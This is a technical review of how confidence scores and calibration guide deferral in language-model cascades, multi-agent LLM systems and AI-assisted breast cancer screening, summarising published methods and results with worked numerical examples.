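Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, note that a cascade does not need calibrated confidences to select which queries to forward. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every confidence and to the threshold leaves the selection unchanged. For example, squaring every confidence and changing the threshold from 0.9 to 0.81 forwards the same queries. An engineer who chooses the threshold by trial on labelled data can therefore ignore this kind of miscalibration, because only the ranking of the queries matters.

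*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a cascade for scoring students' work, with a threshold chosen from values between 0.01 and 0.99. With two Claude models, the cascade cut costs by 76% and median response time by 61% compared with using the large model for everything. Its agreement with the reference scores was not statistically distinguishable from the large model's, although the data are consistent with a loss of up to 0.039 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

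The argument does not apply to every correction, however. Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more. Suppose a network gives one input probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and almost 0, and another 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. At a temperature of 2, their highest probabilities fall to 0.60 and 0.57. A cascade that can defer only one of them to the larger model would choose the first input without the correction and the second with it. Miscalibration can also distort the ranking if it varies between inputs, as with a speech recogniser that is overconfident only on noisy recordings.

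Recalibration also does not help when many inputs have the same confidence, as with the invented model B. Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o mini gave its chosen answer a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

The case for calibrated values begins with predicting how a cascade will perform. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, prove that

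accuracy of the kept answers ≥ t − ε/q

where t is the threshold, ε the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and q the share of inputs that the small model keeps. With t = 0.90 and ε = 0.02, at least 86% of the kept answers are right if the model keeps half the inputs. If it keeps only a tenth, the guarantee falls to 70%, because all the miscalibration might be in that tenth.

With a calibrated small model, an engineer can also set the threshold from costs, as a hospital can when deciding whether to order further tests. If the large model has an error rate of r, and using it costs c times as much as an error, the small model should keep inputs with a confidence of at least 1 − r − c. For r = 0.10 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.85. Zhang and colleagues prove that a calibration error of ε adds at most ε to the average loss.

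That proof assumes that the large model's error rate does not depend on the small model's confidence. Zellinger and Thomson point out that it usually does, since the small model sends the harder queries to the large one. If the large model is right on 90% of all inputs but only 75% of those where the small model's confidence is 0.80, the threshold of 0.85 defers inputs that the small model should have kept. Calibrating the small model does not correct this error, which has the same cause as the failure on X and Y.

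Calibration also makes models easier to replace. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate temperature to each model and use one threshold for all of them, so a new model needs little more than its own temperature. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, a cascade of an 8-billion and a 26-billion-parameter model averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the larger model alone, and avoided about 47% of the calls to the larger model. Computation, estimated from model size, fell by only 16% because the small model ran on every question. The method also combines the two models' outputs on some deferred questions, so the gain in accuracy cannot be attributed entirely to calibration.

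Placing three models that use less computation before a large ImageNet classifier reduced total computation by 63% and lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 86.1%. With six such models, total computation was higher than with three, and accuracy fell to 85.7%. Each extra model adds computation and gives the cascade another opportunity to accept a wrong answer.

Longer cascades are also harder to tune. Trying 40 values for each threshold takes 40 trials with two models but 40⁴, or 2.56 million, with five. Zellinger and Thomson avoid this search by calculating a cascade's accuracy from calibrated confidences. For two models with confidences p₁ and p₂, and with E for the average, the calculation is

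P(right) = P(p₁ > t) · E[p₁ | p₁ > t] + P(p₁ ≤ t) · E[p₂ | p₁ ≤ t]

The last term accounts for the large model receiving harder queries. It is correct only if the large model's confidence stays calibrated on those queries, and calibration over all queries does not guarantee that.

To estimate the terms for a longer cascade, Zellinger and Thomson use *copulas*, functions that describe how strongly two quantities vary together, separately from how each is distributed. They fit one copula to each pair of neighbouring models, each described by a single number, and assume that a model's confidence depends on earlier models only through the one just before it. An optimiser can then adjust all the thresholds at once. The method relies on good calibration, so they first stretch out each model's raw probabilities near 1 and then calibrate the model on about 300 examples. The stretching reduced expected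 calibration error (ECE) by 28.2% on average.

They tested this on all 26 cascades that can be built from five Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, measuring the area under a curve of error against cost, where lower is better. For cascades of three or more models, the area was 4.3% smaller than with a general-purpose search method and 2.0% smaller than with a fine grid of thresholds. With at most 30 training examples, the advantages grew to 10.2% and 5.6%. For two models, the method did about as well as the alternatives. Calibrated values are therefore most useful for tuning when the cascade is long or labelled data are scarce, while an engineer with two models and plenty of data can rely on the ranking.

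### Training the small model to be unsure when it is wrong

The ranking itself can be improved by further training. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, present Gatekeeper, a loss function for fine-tuning the small model:

L = α · L_right + (1 − α) · L_wrong

L_right is the ordinary log loss on training examples that the model currently gets right. L_wrong applies to those it gets wrong, and is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. A low α mainly trains the model to give less confident predictions when it is wrong, and a high α mainly preserves its correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as calibration, but they mainly measure discrimination.

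*Deferral performance* is 0 if the cascade does no better than deferring at random and 1 if the small model defers every input it gets wrong before any it gets right. The paper reports that, with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, Gatekeeper improved deferral performance over an untuned small model by factors of 7 and 10 on two sets of science questions. Instructing the model to express low confidence, or to answer "N" when uncertain, did not reliably help. When α was low, the small model often became less accurate overall because training favored easy inputs over hard ones.

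In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested Gatekeeper with a fixed threshold of 0.7. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, with deferral performance in brackets.

| Model or cascade | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 75.2 (0.674) | 35.7 (0.496) |
| Cascade, α = 0.1 | 58.4 (0.861) | 68.7 (0.986) |
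| Cascade, α = 0.5 | 90.0 (0.743) | 72.9 (0.748) |
| Cascade, α = 0.9 | 92.2 (0.686) | 74.4 (0.667) |
| Large model alone | 94.1 | 77.1 |

The CIFAR-10 cascade with α = 0.1 had the best deferral performance on that data set but was less accurate than the small model alone. The large model is wrong on only 5.9% of the images, so the small model must have misclassified at least 35.7% of all images with a confidence of 0.7 or more. Of the images it did not pass to the large model, it classified at most 62% correctly. Its confidence ranked the images well, but the values were far too high for a threshold of 0.7, and the engineer would have had to raise the threshold or recalibrate the model.

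Mitra and colleagues also report that the cascade reduced carbon emissions tenfold on CIFAR-100. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that it sent 79% of the undistorted images to the large model.

Gatekeeper helped less on degraded images. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced deferral performance with α = 0.9 from 0.686 to about 0.35. The large model was still much more accurate than the small one, and better deferral could have raised the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both models to below 10% accuracy, so no deferral rule could have helped much.

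When CIFAR-10 images deteriorated gradually over 30 frames, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, yet the share of images that the small model deferred also fell, from 51% to between 34% and 39%. The cascade's answers changed less from frame to frame, so an operator who monitored only their stability would have thought the cascade was working better.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

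An engineer can look for one confidence threshold with a known error rate instead of calibrating every confidence value. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Its cascade starts with cheap models and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human judges. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on chatbot answers, the cascade reached over 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the pairs, even with models as small as Mistral-7B. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement on these pairs.

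*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find the threshold. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α (unrelated to Gatekeeper's α) and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. For each candidate threshold, starting at 0.999 and moving down, the procedure counts the labelled answers above it and the errors among them. It then calculates the highest true error rate compatible with those counts and looks for a threshold where this upper limit is at most α.

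Suppose α and δ are both 5%, and 300 answers lie above a threshold. If 9 of them are wrong, the measured error rate is 3% but the upper limit is 5.2%, so the threshold fails. With 8 errors, the limit is 4.8% and the threshold passes. The guarantee does not require calibrated confidence, because the procedure measures the error rate directly. But if confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, few answers might lie above any threshold that passes, and the larger model would then have to handle most inputs. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) recalibrates small models' stated confidence, applies a similar guarantee to it, and defers to a person.

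Wu and colleagues extend Jung and colleagues' method so that the weak model benefits from earlier deferrals. Whenever the strong model answers a query, it also writes a general strategy for solving similar ones, and the system adds the most relevant strategies to the weak model's later prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the strong one, this reduced calls to the strong model by up to 48% compared with the original method and raised the system's accuracy by up to 6.35%. The confidence threshold comes from tests made before the system has collected any strategies, so the guarantee holds only if the strategies do not raise the error rate among answers with confidence above the threshold. The paper's theory assumes that they do not.

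Dou and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with a *prediction set*, a list of answers that is likely to include the right one. They run each model 16 times on a question and count how often each answer appears. They use labelled questions to set how frequent an answer must be to enter the set, so that the set omits the right answer on at most a fraction α of questions. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system returns it, and otherwise it defers. Suppose the small model's counts for four options are 10, 4, 1 and 1. If an answer must appear in at least half of the runs, only the first enters the set and the system returns it. If a fifth of the runs is enough, the set has two answers and the question goes to the large model.

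The probability that a system of K models accepts a single answer that is wrong is at most Kα. This limits the errors as a share of all questions, whereas Jung and colleagues limit them as a share of the answers above the threshold. With α = 5%, a small model that keeps only 20% of the questions could be wrong on a quarter of the ones it keeps without breaking the guarantee. If the last model's set also contains several answers, the system returns the most frequent one, which the guarantee does not cover.

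Dou and colleagues' method beat the best tuned threshold in most comparisons across 18 sets of multiple-choice questions and four model families. But sampling is expensive. Zellinger and Thomson note that one call to Llama 3.1 405B typically cost about as much as 15 calls to the 8-billion-parameter version, so an engineer who would need 16 samples from the small model might as well call the large one once.

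Both kinds of guarantee require the labelled examples to come from the same population as the questions the system later receives. A guarantee certified on clear images would not cover the noisy images that Mitra and colleagues tested, where the small model kept more of its wrong answers.

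## Language-model agents that pass each other a probability

When a cascade defers, the larger model usually starts again from the original input. In many systems of language-model agents, the second model instead builds on the first one's answer. An *agent* here is a language model that works in several steps and may use tools such as a search engine. To find out when a film's director was born, one agent might look up the director and pass the name to a second agent, which looks up the date. In other systems, the first agent answers the whole question and the second checks the answer. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much the second agent relies on what it receives.

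### How errors build up over steps

When a task has five steps that each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if errors are independent. If the same 10% of tasks fail at every step, 90% of tasks succeed. If no two steps ever fail on the same task, each step fails on a different 10% of tasks, and half succeed. An agent that gives every step a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so an engineer cannot work out how often the whole task succeeds from calibrated step confidences alone.

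For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between them raises the chance that both succeed from 81% to 85.5%. For longer tasks, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to calculate the chance that every step succeeds. The exact method multiplies each step's probability of success *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. This works for any kind of dependence, but it assumes that no later step can repair an earlier failure.

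Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text commands. Steps tended to succeed or fail together in both models they tested, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the success rate for all but the shortest tasks. In chains of questions without such actions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Because positive dependence makes the product too low, it cannot explain a system's overconfidence about long tasks. The more likely cause is that the system's confidence in the individual steps is too high.

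### How agents respond to wrong answers

An agent that receives another agent's answer can correct an error in it, but can also abandon a right answer because of that error. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent draft an answer and a second give the final answer, using the draft and its own evidence. The second agent could solve 2,667 cases from the evidence alone, but got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after reading the draft. In the worst combination of model and task, the share was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these errors, and 77 repeated the draft's wrong answer. Instructing the second agent to put its evidence first did not help, and neither did labelling the draft as unverified.

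Withholding every draft can lower accuracy, because some drafts are right. On questions that required a database query, removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, but removing right ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points, depending on the task. Gong and colleagues calculate that removing drafts raises overall accuracy only if at least 66% of the removed drafts are wrong on the database questions, and at least 94% on one set of questions that combine several facts. These thresholds resemble those a hospital derives from the harms of false alarms and misses, and applying them requires a probability that the draft is wrong.

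### Training agents to send a probability and use it

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MASCAL, a method that trains agents to supply the probability that an answer is right and to act on it. In the main test, a planner breaks a question into parts. The first agent, which may search once, answers the first part, quotes up to two supporting sentences and attaches its probability. The second agent may search twice more before it answers the full question. If it uses one search to check the first answer, it has one left for the rest of the question.

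Each agent gives its answer and then writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it. Next it has to choose between two special tokens, one for high confidence (H) and one for low (L). The system calculates the confidence from the raw scores of both tokens instead of relying on the choice:

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

For example, scores of 3 and 1 give c = σ(3 − 1) = 0.88. Because c changes smoothly with the scores, training can adjust it directly, which is impossible with a number that the agent writes as text.

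Training uses three signals. The first rewards right answers. The agent attempts each question eight times, and training makes the reasoning, searches and answers of the more successful attempts more likely. The second rewards the written analysis by 1 minus the answer's Brier score, which teaches the agent to write analyses that help separate right answers from wrong ones. The third is the log loss of the confidence c, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It adjusts the confidence directly rather than through the text. On average, the second and third signals are both best when c equals the actual frequency of right answers.

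Fan and colleagues train the first agent on half of the questions, then freeze it and have it write reports on the other half. The second agent trains on these reports, which include uncertain and wrong ones in realistic proportions. To teach it to use the probability, the method gives more weight to the tokens that depend on it. It computes how likely each token was with the probability visible, and how likely the same token would have been with a note that the probability is unavailable. If Δ is the difference between the two log probabilities, the weight is

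w = 1 + 0.5(s − s̄), with s = tanh|Δ|

where s̄ is the average of s over the whole attempt. Suppose a token that starts another search has a probability of 0.6 when the sender's confidence is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden. Then s is 0.6, and if s̄ is 0.1, the weight is 1.25. The weight makes the training signal for that token stronger, but whether the search becomes more or less likely still depends on whether the attempt led to a right answer.

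### What the number adds

Fan and colleagues tested three arrangements: a sequential hand-off, a merge in which the second agent combines two independent reports on the same part of the question, and a review of a complete answer. The table gives percentage accuracy, with each column averaged over three question sets. All the agents start from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. ConfMAD and DMAD are earlier methods that also pass confidence between agents.

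| Method | Hand-off | Two reports merged | Review, logic | Review, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | 50.5 | 50.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Trained agents, no confidence passed | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| ConfMAD | 46.8 | 48.4 | 63.4 | 52.4 |
| DMAD | 49.8 | 50.1 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| MASCAL | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MASCAL, number hidden in use | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| MASCAL, number random in use | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
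| MASCAL, no calibration loss for the receiver | 52.4 | 51.8 | 74.5 | 78.1 |

Without confidence, the sequential hand-off was worse than one agent working alone, but with calibrated confidence it was 8.5 points better. Hiding the confidence from the trained second agent removed all of this gain. That test may somewhat overstate the value of the confidence, because the second agent had learned to expect it.

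Most of MASCAL's gains in answer review must come from effects of its training other than the passed probability, because on mathematics it was still 4.5 points better with its probability hidden than agents that passed no confidence. A reviewer can check a mathematical solution step by step, so it has less need of the sender's confidence. Random probabilities reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 73.1%, so a misleading probability was worse than none.

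Removing the calibration loss from the receiver's training lowered accuracy with two merged reports to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of agents that passed no confidence. The incoming probabilities still came from senders trained with the loss, so this result shows that the receiver did worse without calibration training of its own. Fan and colleagues conclude from it that an uncalibrated signal can mislead the receiver more than no signal, but the result with random numbers is better evidence that bad probabilities do harm.

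The sender's confidence helped predict whether its answer was correct. On answers to the first part of a question, it had a Brier score of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.158 and 0.789 for agents trained only to answer correctly. When the agents instead wrote their confidence as text, AUROC on the logic questions fell to 0.50, which is chance. When the sender's confidence was low, receivers searched more often and, in reviews, changed the answer more often.

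The second agent also attaches a probability to the final answer. If the system returned only the most confident 20% of its answers, 86% to 97% of them were right, depending on the task. Using this confidence to choose which answers to recheck helped much less. Another round of searching on the least confident 20% raised accuracy in the hand-off by 0.74 points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17.

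The researchers also tested the same agents, without more training, on questions that needed two or three hand-offs. With three, MASCAL had an accuracy of 20.2% and a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 17.2% and 0.674 for the agents that passed no confidence, which were evidently very overconfident. But MASCAL was not well calibrated either, since a constant confidence of 0.20 would have had a better Brier score, about 0.161. Its confidence still ranked answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.76.

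MASCAL also improved accuracy with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but Fan and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion. All agents came from the same model family and had fixed roles, and every question had an answer that a program could mark right or wrong. It is unknown how a receiver would treat a probability from a different kind of model, or one attached to a report with no single right answer.

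### When passing confidence does not help

ConfMAD and DMAD did worse than trained agents that passed no confidence in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. ConfMAD calculates confidence from the probability of the generated text and recalibrates it afterwards. On mathematics it scored 52.4%, lower even than the 60.2% of untrained agents that passed no confidence.

DMAD had done well in its original setting. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* for debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They use a simple model, in which an agent counts the answers it sees, to argue that ordinary debate does not improve answers on average. Suppose an agent has 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer a probability of 60%. If three of the next five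 answers it reads are right, the right answer has 9 counts out of 15, which is still 60%.

Weighting answers by confidence can raise the probability an agent gives to the right answer. Suppose an agent starts with 6 of its 10 counts on the right answer, then receives three right answers and two wrong ones. If the right answers come with confidence 0.8 and the wrong ones with 0.4, the right answer ends with 8.4 counts out of 13.2, or 64%. If all five answers come with the same confidence, the probability stays at 60%, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. Debate therefore needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

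Zhu and colleagues train agents to state a calibrated confidence score from 0 to 10 and to consider the other agents' scores. They report higher accuracy than ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions. In the answer reviews by Fan and colleagues, however, the confidence that DMAD gave its final answers had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance and too low to be a useful guide.

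Untrained agents can also become more confident just by talking to each other. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points during discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points during those that ended with a right one. Confidence was near 90% at the end of the discussions that reached a wrong answer.

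### False consensus

Many systems use agreement among agents as a measure of confidence. As with averaged forecasts, the usefulness of this measure depends on how correlated the agents' errors are, and communication between the agents can change that correlation.

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied panels of agents that choose an answer by vote. The researchers combined four open-weight models with five ways of prompting to make 20 agents. The agents either worked independently or communicated in one of four patterns. In a debate, each agent saw all the others' first answers, while in a chain it saw the answers of every agent before it.

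When used as a confidence, the share of votes for the winning answer was too low in independent panels on school mathematics, because mistaken agents gave many different wrong answers. A chain made it too high on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After reading earlier answers, 31.7% of the agents that were right when working alone became wrong, while 9.5% of those that were wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points because most agents had been wrong to begin with, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed that the vote share had become too high.

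Agents based on different models had a correlation of about 0.35 between their errors even when they didn't communicate. The correlation rose by 0.10 when agents used the same model, by only 0.01 when they used the same prompt, by 0.12 when they communicated in a debate, and by 0.18 when they communicated in a chain. Giving copies of one model different roles therefore does little to make their votes independent.

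Huang and colleagues propose CAGE-CAL, which estimates the probability that the panel's answer is right from the relations among the agents. For each question, it builds two graphs of the panel, one from the run in which the agents communicate and one from an extra run of the whole panel in which they don't. Both graphs record which agents give the same answer, use the same model or prompt, and tended to be right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The first graph also records which agents saw each other's answers. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes the probability from both lists and the difference between them.

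Averaged over five question sets and all five arrangements, the raw vote share had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18.0% and an AUROC of 0.728. Recalibrating the vote share reduced its ECE to 7.0% but barely changed its AUROC (0.726), because recalibration could not separate independent agreement from copied agreement. CAGE-CAL had an ECE of 5.6% and an AUROC of 0.836. On a communication pattern that was not in its training data, it had an ECE of 6.6% and an AUROC of 0.822.

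Most of the benefit came from modelling the relations among the agents, and the comparison with the silent run added little. A version that used only the graph of the communicating panel had an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the second graph raised it to 0.819. Calibrated confidence also helped to choose among communication patterns. Picking the pattern with the highest calibrated confidence for each question gave 67.2% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed pattern.

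### Calibrating a whole run

CAGE-CAL calibrates the system's final answer instead of each component's confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does the same for a single agent that works in many steps. An early mistake can lead such an agent to write a wrong answer with high confidence, so the probabilities of its last few tokens may look normal.

Their method condenses the token probabilities of the whole run into 48 features. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what the first and last steps look like, and the length of the run. A weighted sum of the features, passed through σ, gives the probability that the run succeeded. This linear model can learn from a few hundred labelled runs, where larger neural networks overfitted or gave unstable results. One version keeps only the most useful features. The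 table compares it with two simpler methods.

| Question set | Measure | Stated confidence | Last step, with temperature | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | ECE | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | ECE | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | ECE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
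| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the method mostly improved calibration. AUROC hardly changed, so the method mainly lowered confidence to match the agent's low success rate, and the confidence scores still did not reliably distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

A calibrator of this kind may fail on a new task. One trained on another set of multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one calibrator on seven data sets and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686).

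A whole-system calibrator can account for dependence between steps without an explicit formula for it. But it produces the final probability only after the run ends, when a person can use it to decide whether to accept the answer. A probability passed between agents, as in MASCAL, can prompt another search during the run. An engineer could combine the two approaches by training the agents to exchange probabilities and then calibrating the system's output.

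Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate each agent's risk of error, though also only after the run. Their model examines each message together with the receiver's response, and learns separately how the exchange affects the receiver's risk if the sender was right and if it was wrong. An upstream error can therefore lower the estimated risk when the receiver visibly corrects it. For the final agent, this approach raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over a method that examined only the receiver's text. The models had at most 4 billion parameters.

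### What remains unmeasured

Most evaluations of agents' confidence look only at the final answer. Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration separately at fixed points during a run. In their tests with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all points also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Such measurements need a lot of data. If one in ten of the remaining error-free runs goes wrong at each step, only about 120 of 1,000 are still error-free after 20 steps.

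The final answer can also be right while the information behind it is wrong. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) distributed facts about a patient or a disaster among several agents and gave one of them misleading evidence. Agents working together in the usual way answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% on reconstructing the facts. When the system wrote broader clinical plans from shared information that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct facts. A probability calibrated against the original answers would not show that the shared information was wrong.

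A confidence value may also change meaning as it moves through a system. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that drafts replies about company policy. The model's confidence in a draft first helps software decide whether a person should review it, and later appears in an audit record. Ranking drafts for review requires only good discrimination, but an automatic threshold requires values that stay reliable. According to the survey, how to preserve a signal's meaning between components and how to test whether a system has done so are open problems.

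A calibrated risk of failure is not enough to decide whether to interrupt an agent. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, even though one agent is about to open the wrong file, which is easy to undo, and the other is about to email the wrong person. Lin and colleagues define the value of intervening as the expected result with the intervention minus the expected result without it, and note that the field has no standard way to estimate or test this value.

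## Breast cancer screening that divides mammograms between software and radiologists

In breast cancer screening, software can score each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), decide some cases itself and leave the rest to radiologists, much as a small model in a cascade defers to a larger one.

Most European screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram and a discussion or a third opinion settles doubtful cases. If cancer is still suspected, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In a German study of 461,818 women, radiologists recalled 42 of every 1,000 and found cancer in 6. Screening also misses some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round.

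Two measures describe the balance between these errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall.

### Learning in which score ranges to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system for diagnostic software that a hospital cannot alter, for example because regulators approved it in a fixed form. The software gives each image a score from 0 (no disease) to 1 (disease). The paper calls this a confidence score, although a score of 0.02 can mean high confidence that there is no cancer. CoDoC learns from the software's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease in each past case. It does not use the image.

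Let z be the score and θ the threshold above which the software alone would recall a woman. Let f₁(z) describe how scores are distributed among women with cancer, and r₁(z) the share of those women whom clinicians recall. Let f₀(z) and r₀(z) be the same quantities for women without cancer. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of sensitivity against specificity. Below the threshold, where the software would not recall, the advantage of deferring is

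A(z) = λ · f₁(z) · r₁(z) − (1 − λ) · f₀(z) · r₀(z)

The first term stands for cancers that clinicians would find and the software would miss, and the second for false alarms that clinicians would add. Above the threshold, clinicians can prevent false alarms but may dismiss cancers, so the advantage is

A(z) = (1 − λ) · f₀(z) · (1 − r₀(z)) − λ · f₁(z) · (1 − r₁(z))

CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive. This is the cascade rule, which compares how often each of the two stages is right, but with separate weights for the two kinds of error.

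Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that a middle range of scores below θ contains 10% of the women with cancer and 3% of the others. Clinicians recall half of the women with cancer in this range and 8% of the others. Deferring these cases to clinicians raises sensitivity by 5 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.24 points, so CoDoC defers them. The lowest range contains 2% of the women with cancer and 60% of the others, and clinicians recall 30% of those with cancer and 2% of those without. Deferring these cases would raise sensitivity by 0.6 points and lower specificity by 1.2 points, so CoDoC leaves them to the software, although clinicians would have found some of the cancers.

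A(z) is hard to estimate from few cancers. Trying many pairs of cut-offs doesn't settle on one pair when the data set is small, because many different pairs do equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the data with kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small hump and adds the humps together. The smoothed A(z) crosses zero at definite scores, which become the limits of the deferral ranges. Smoothing and trying cut-offs gave nearly identical results on large data sets, but smoothing did better on an American data set with only 26 cancers for fitting.

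CoDoC does not need calibrated scores. Even if a score of 0.9 is far above the true probability of cancer, past cases still show whether the software or the clinicians do better at that score. But what CoDoC learns applies only to the software, clinicians and patients in those cases.

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table compares two settings of CoDoC that both defer to double reading.

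| Method | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3 | 96.9 |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0 | 95.1 |

Sensitivity is low throughout because cancers that appeared up to three years later count as missed. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC detected cancer as well as double reading did, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians (0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1). The specificities in the table imply a smaller reduction in false positives, about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

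CoDoC also helped on American mammograms from a population the software had not been trained on. After the researchers fitted its deferral rule to 8,783 local examinations, CoDoC raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points or specificity by 3.2 over a single radiologist, depending on the setting, with 55% fewer readings.

CoDoC's results for tuberculosis were less uniform. The researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, where either software or a radiologist can decide who needs a laboratory test. For three of five commercial products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at similar sensitivity, and radiologists read about one X-ray in three or four. It did not improve on the two most accurate products. The researchers checked whether any other rule could by allowing up to ten deferral ranges and fitting them directly to the test data. The gain was still close to zero,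 even though fitting to the test data should make a rule look better than it is. Radiologists were evidently not much better than these two products in any range of scores.

That test covers only rules based on the score. A rule that also used the patient's age, for instance, might find groups for whom clinicians do better. Among women over 70 in the English data, the software had clearly lower specificity than the first radiologist. Even without the women's ages, CoDoC deferred more of their cases to clinicians and recovered much of the lost specificity, but it did not outperform the radiologist.

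### Letting the software decide only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave their software two outputs, a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. Two radiologists read the mammogram if the uncertainty is high, whatever the probability. Otherwise, the software uses the probability alone to decide whether to recall the woman. In the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Verboom explains that the probability is not always a good guide to certainty because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

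Even when a model is calibrated, the uncertainty of its estimate can be a reason to send a mammogram to a radiologist. Suppose software gives two women a 3% probability of cancer. The first mammogram resembles thousands of earlier ones, of which 3% showed cancer. The second shows unusually dense tissue, and running the network repeatedly with random units switched off gives estimates from 0.1% to 12%. The average may be right for both kinds of mammogram, but a radiologist is more likely to improve on the second estimate.

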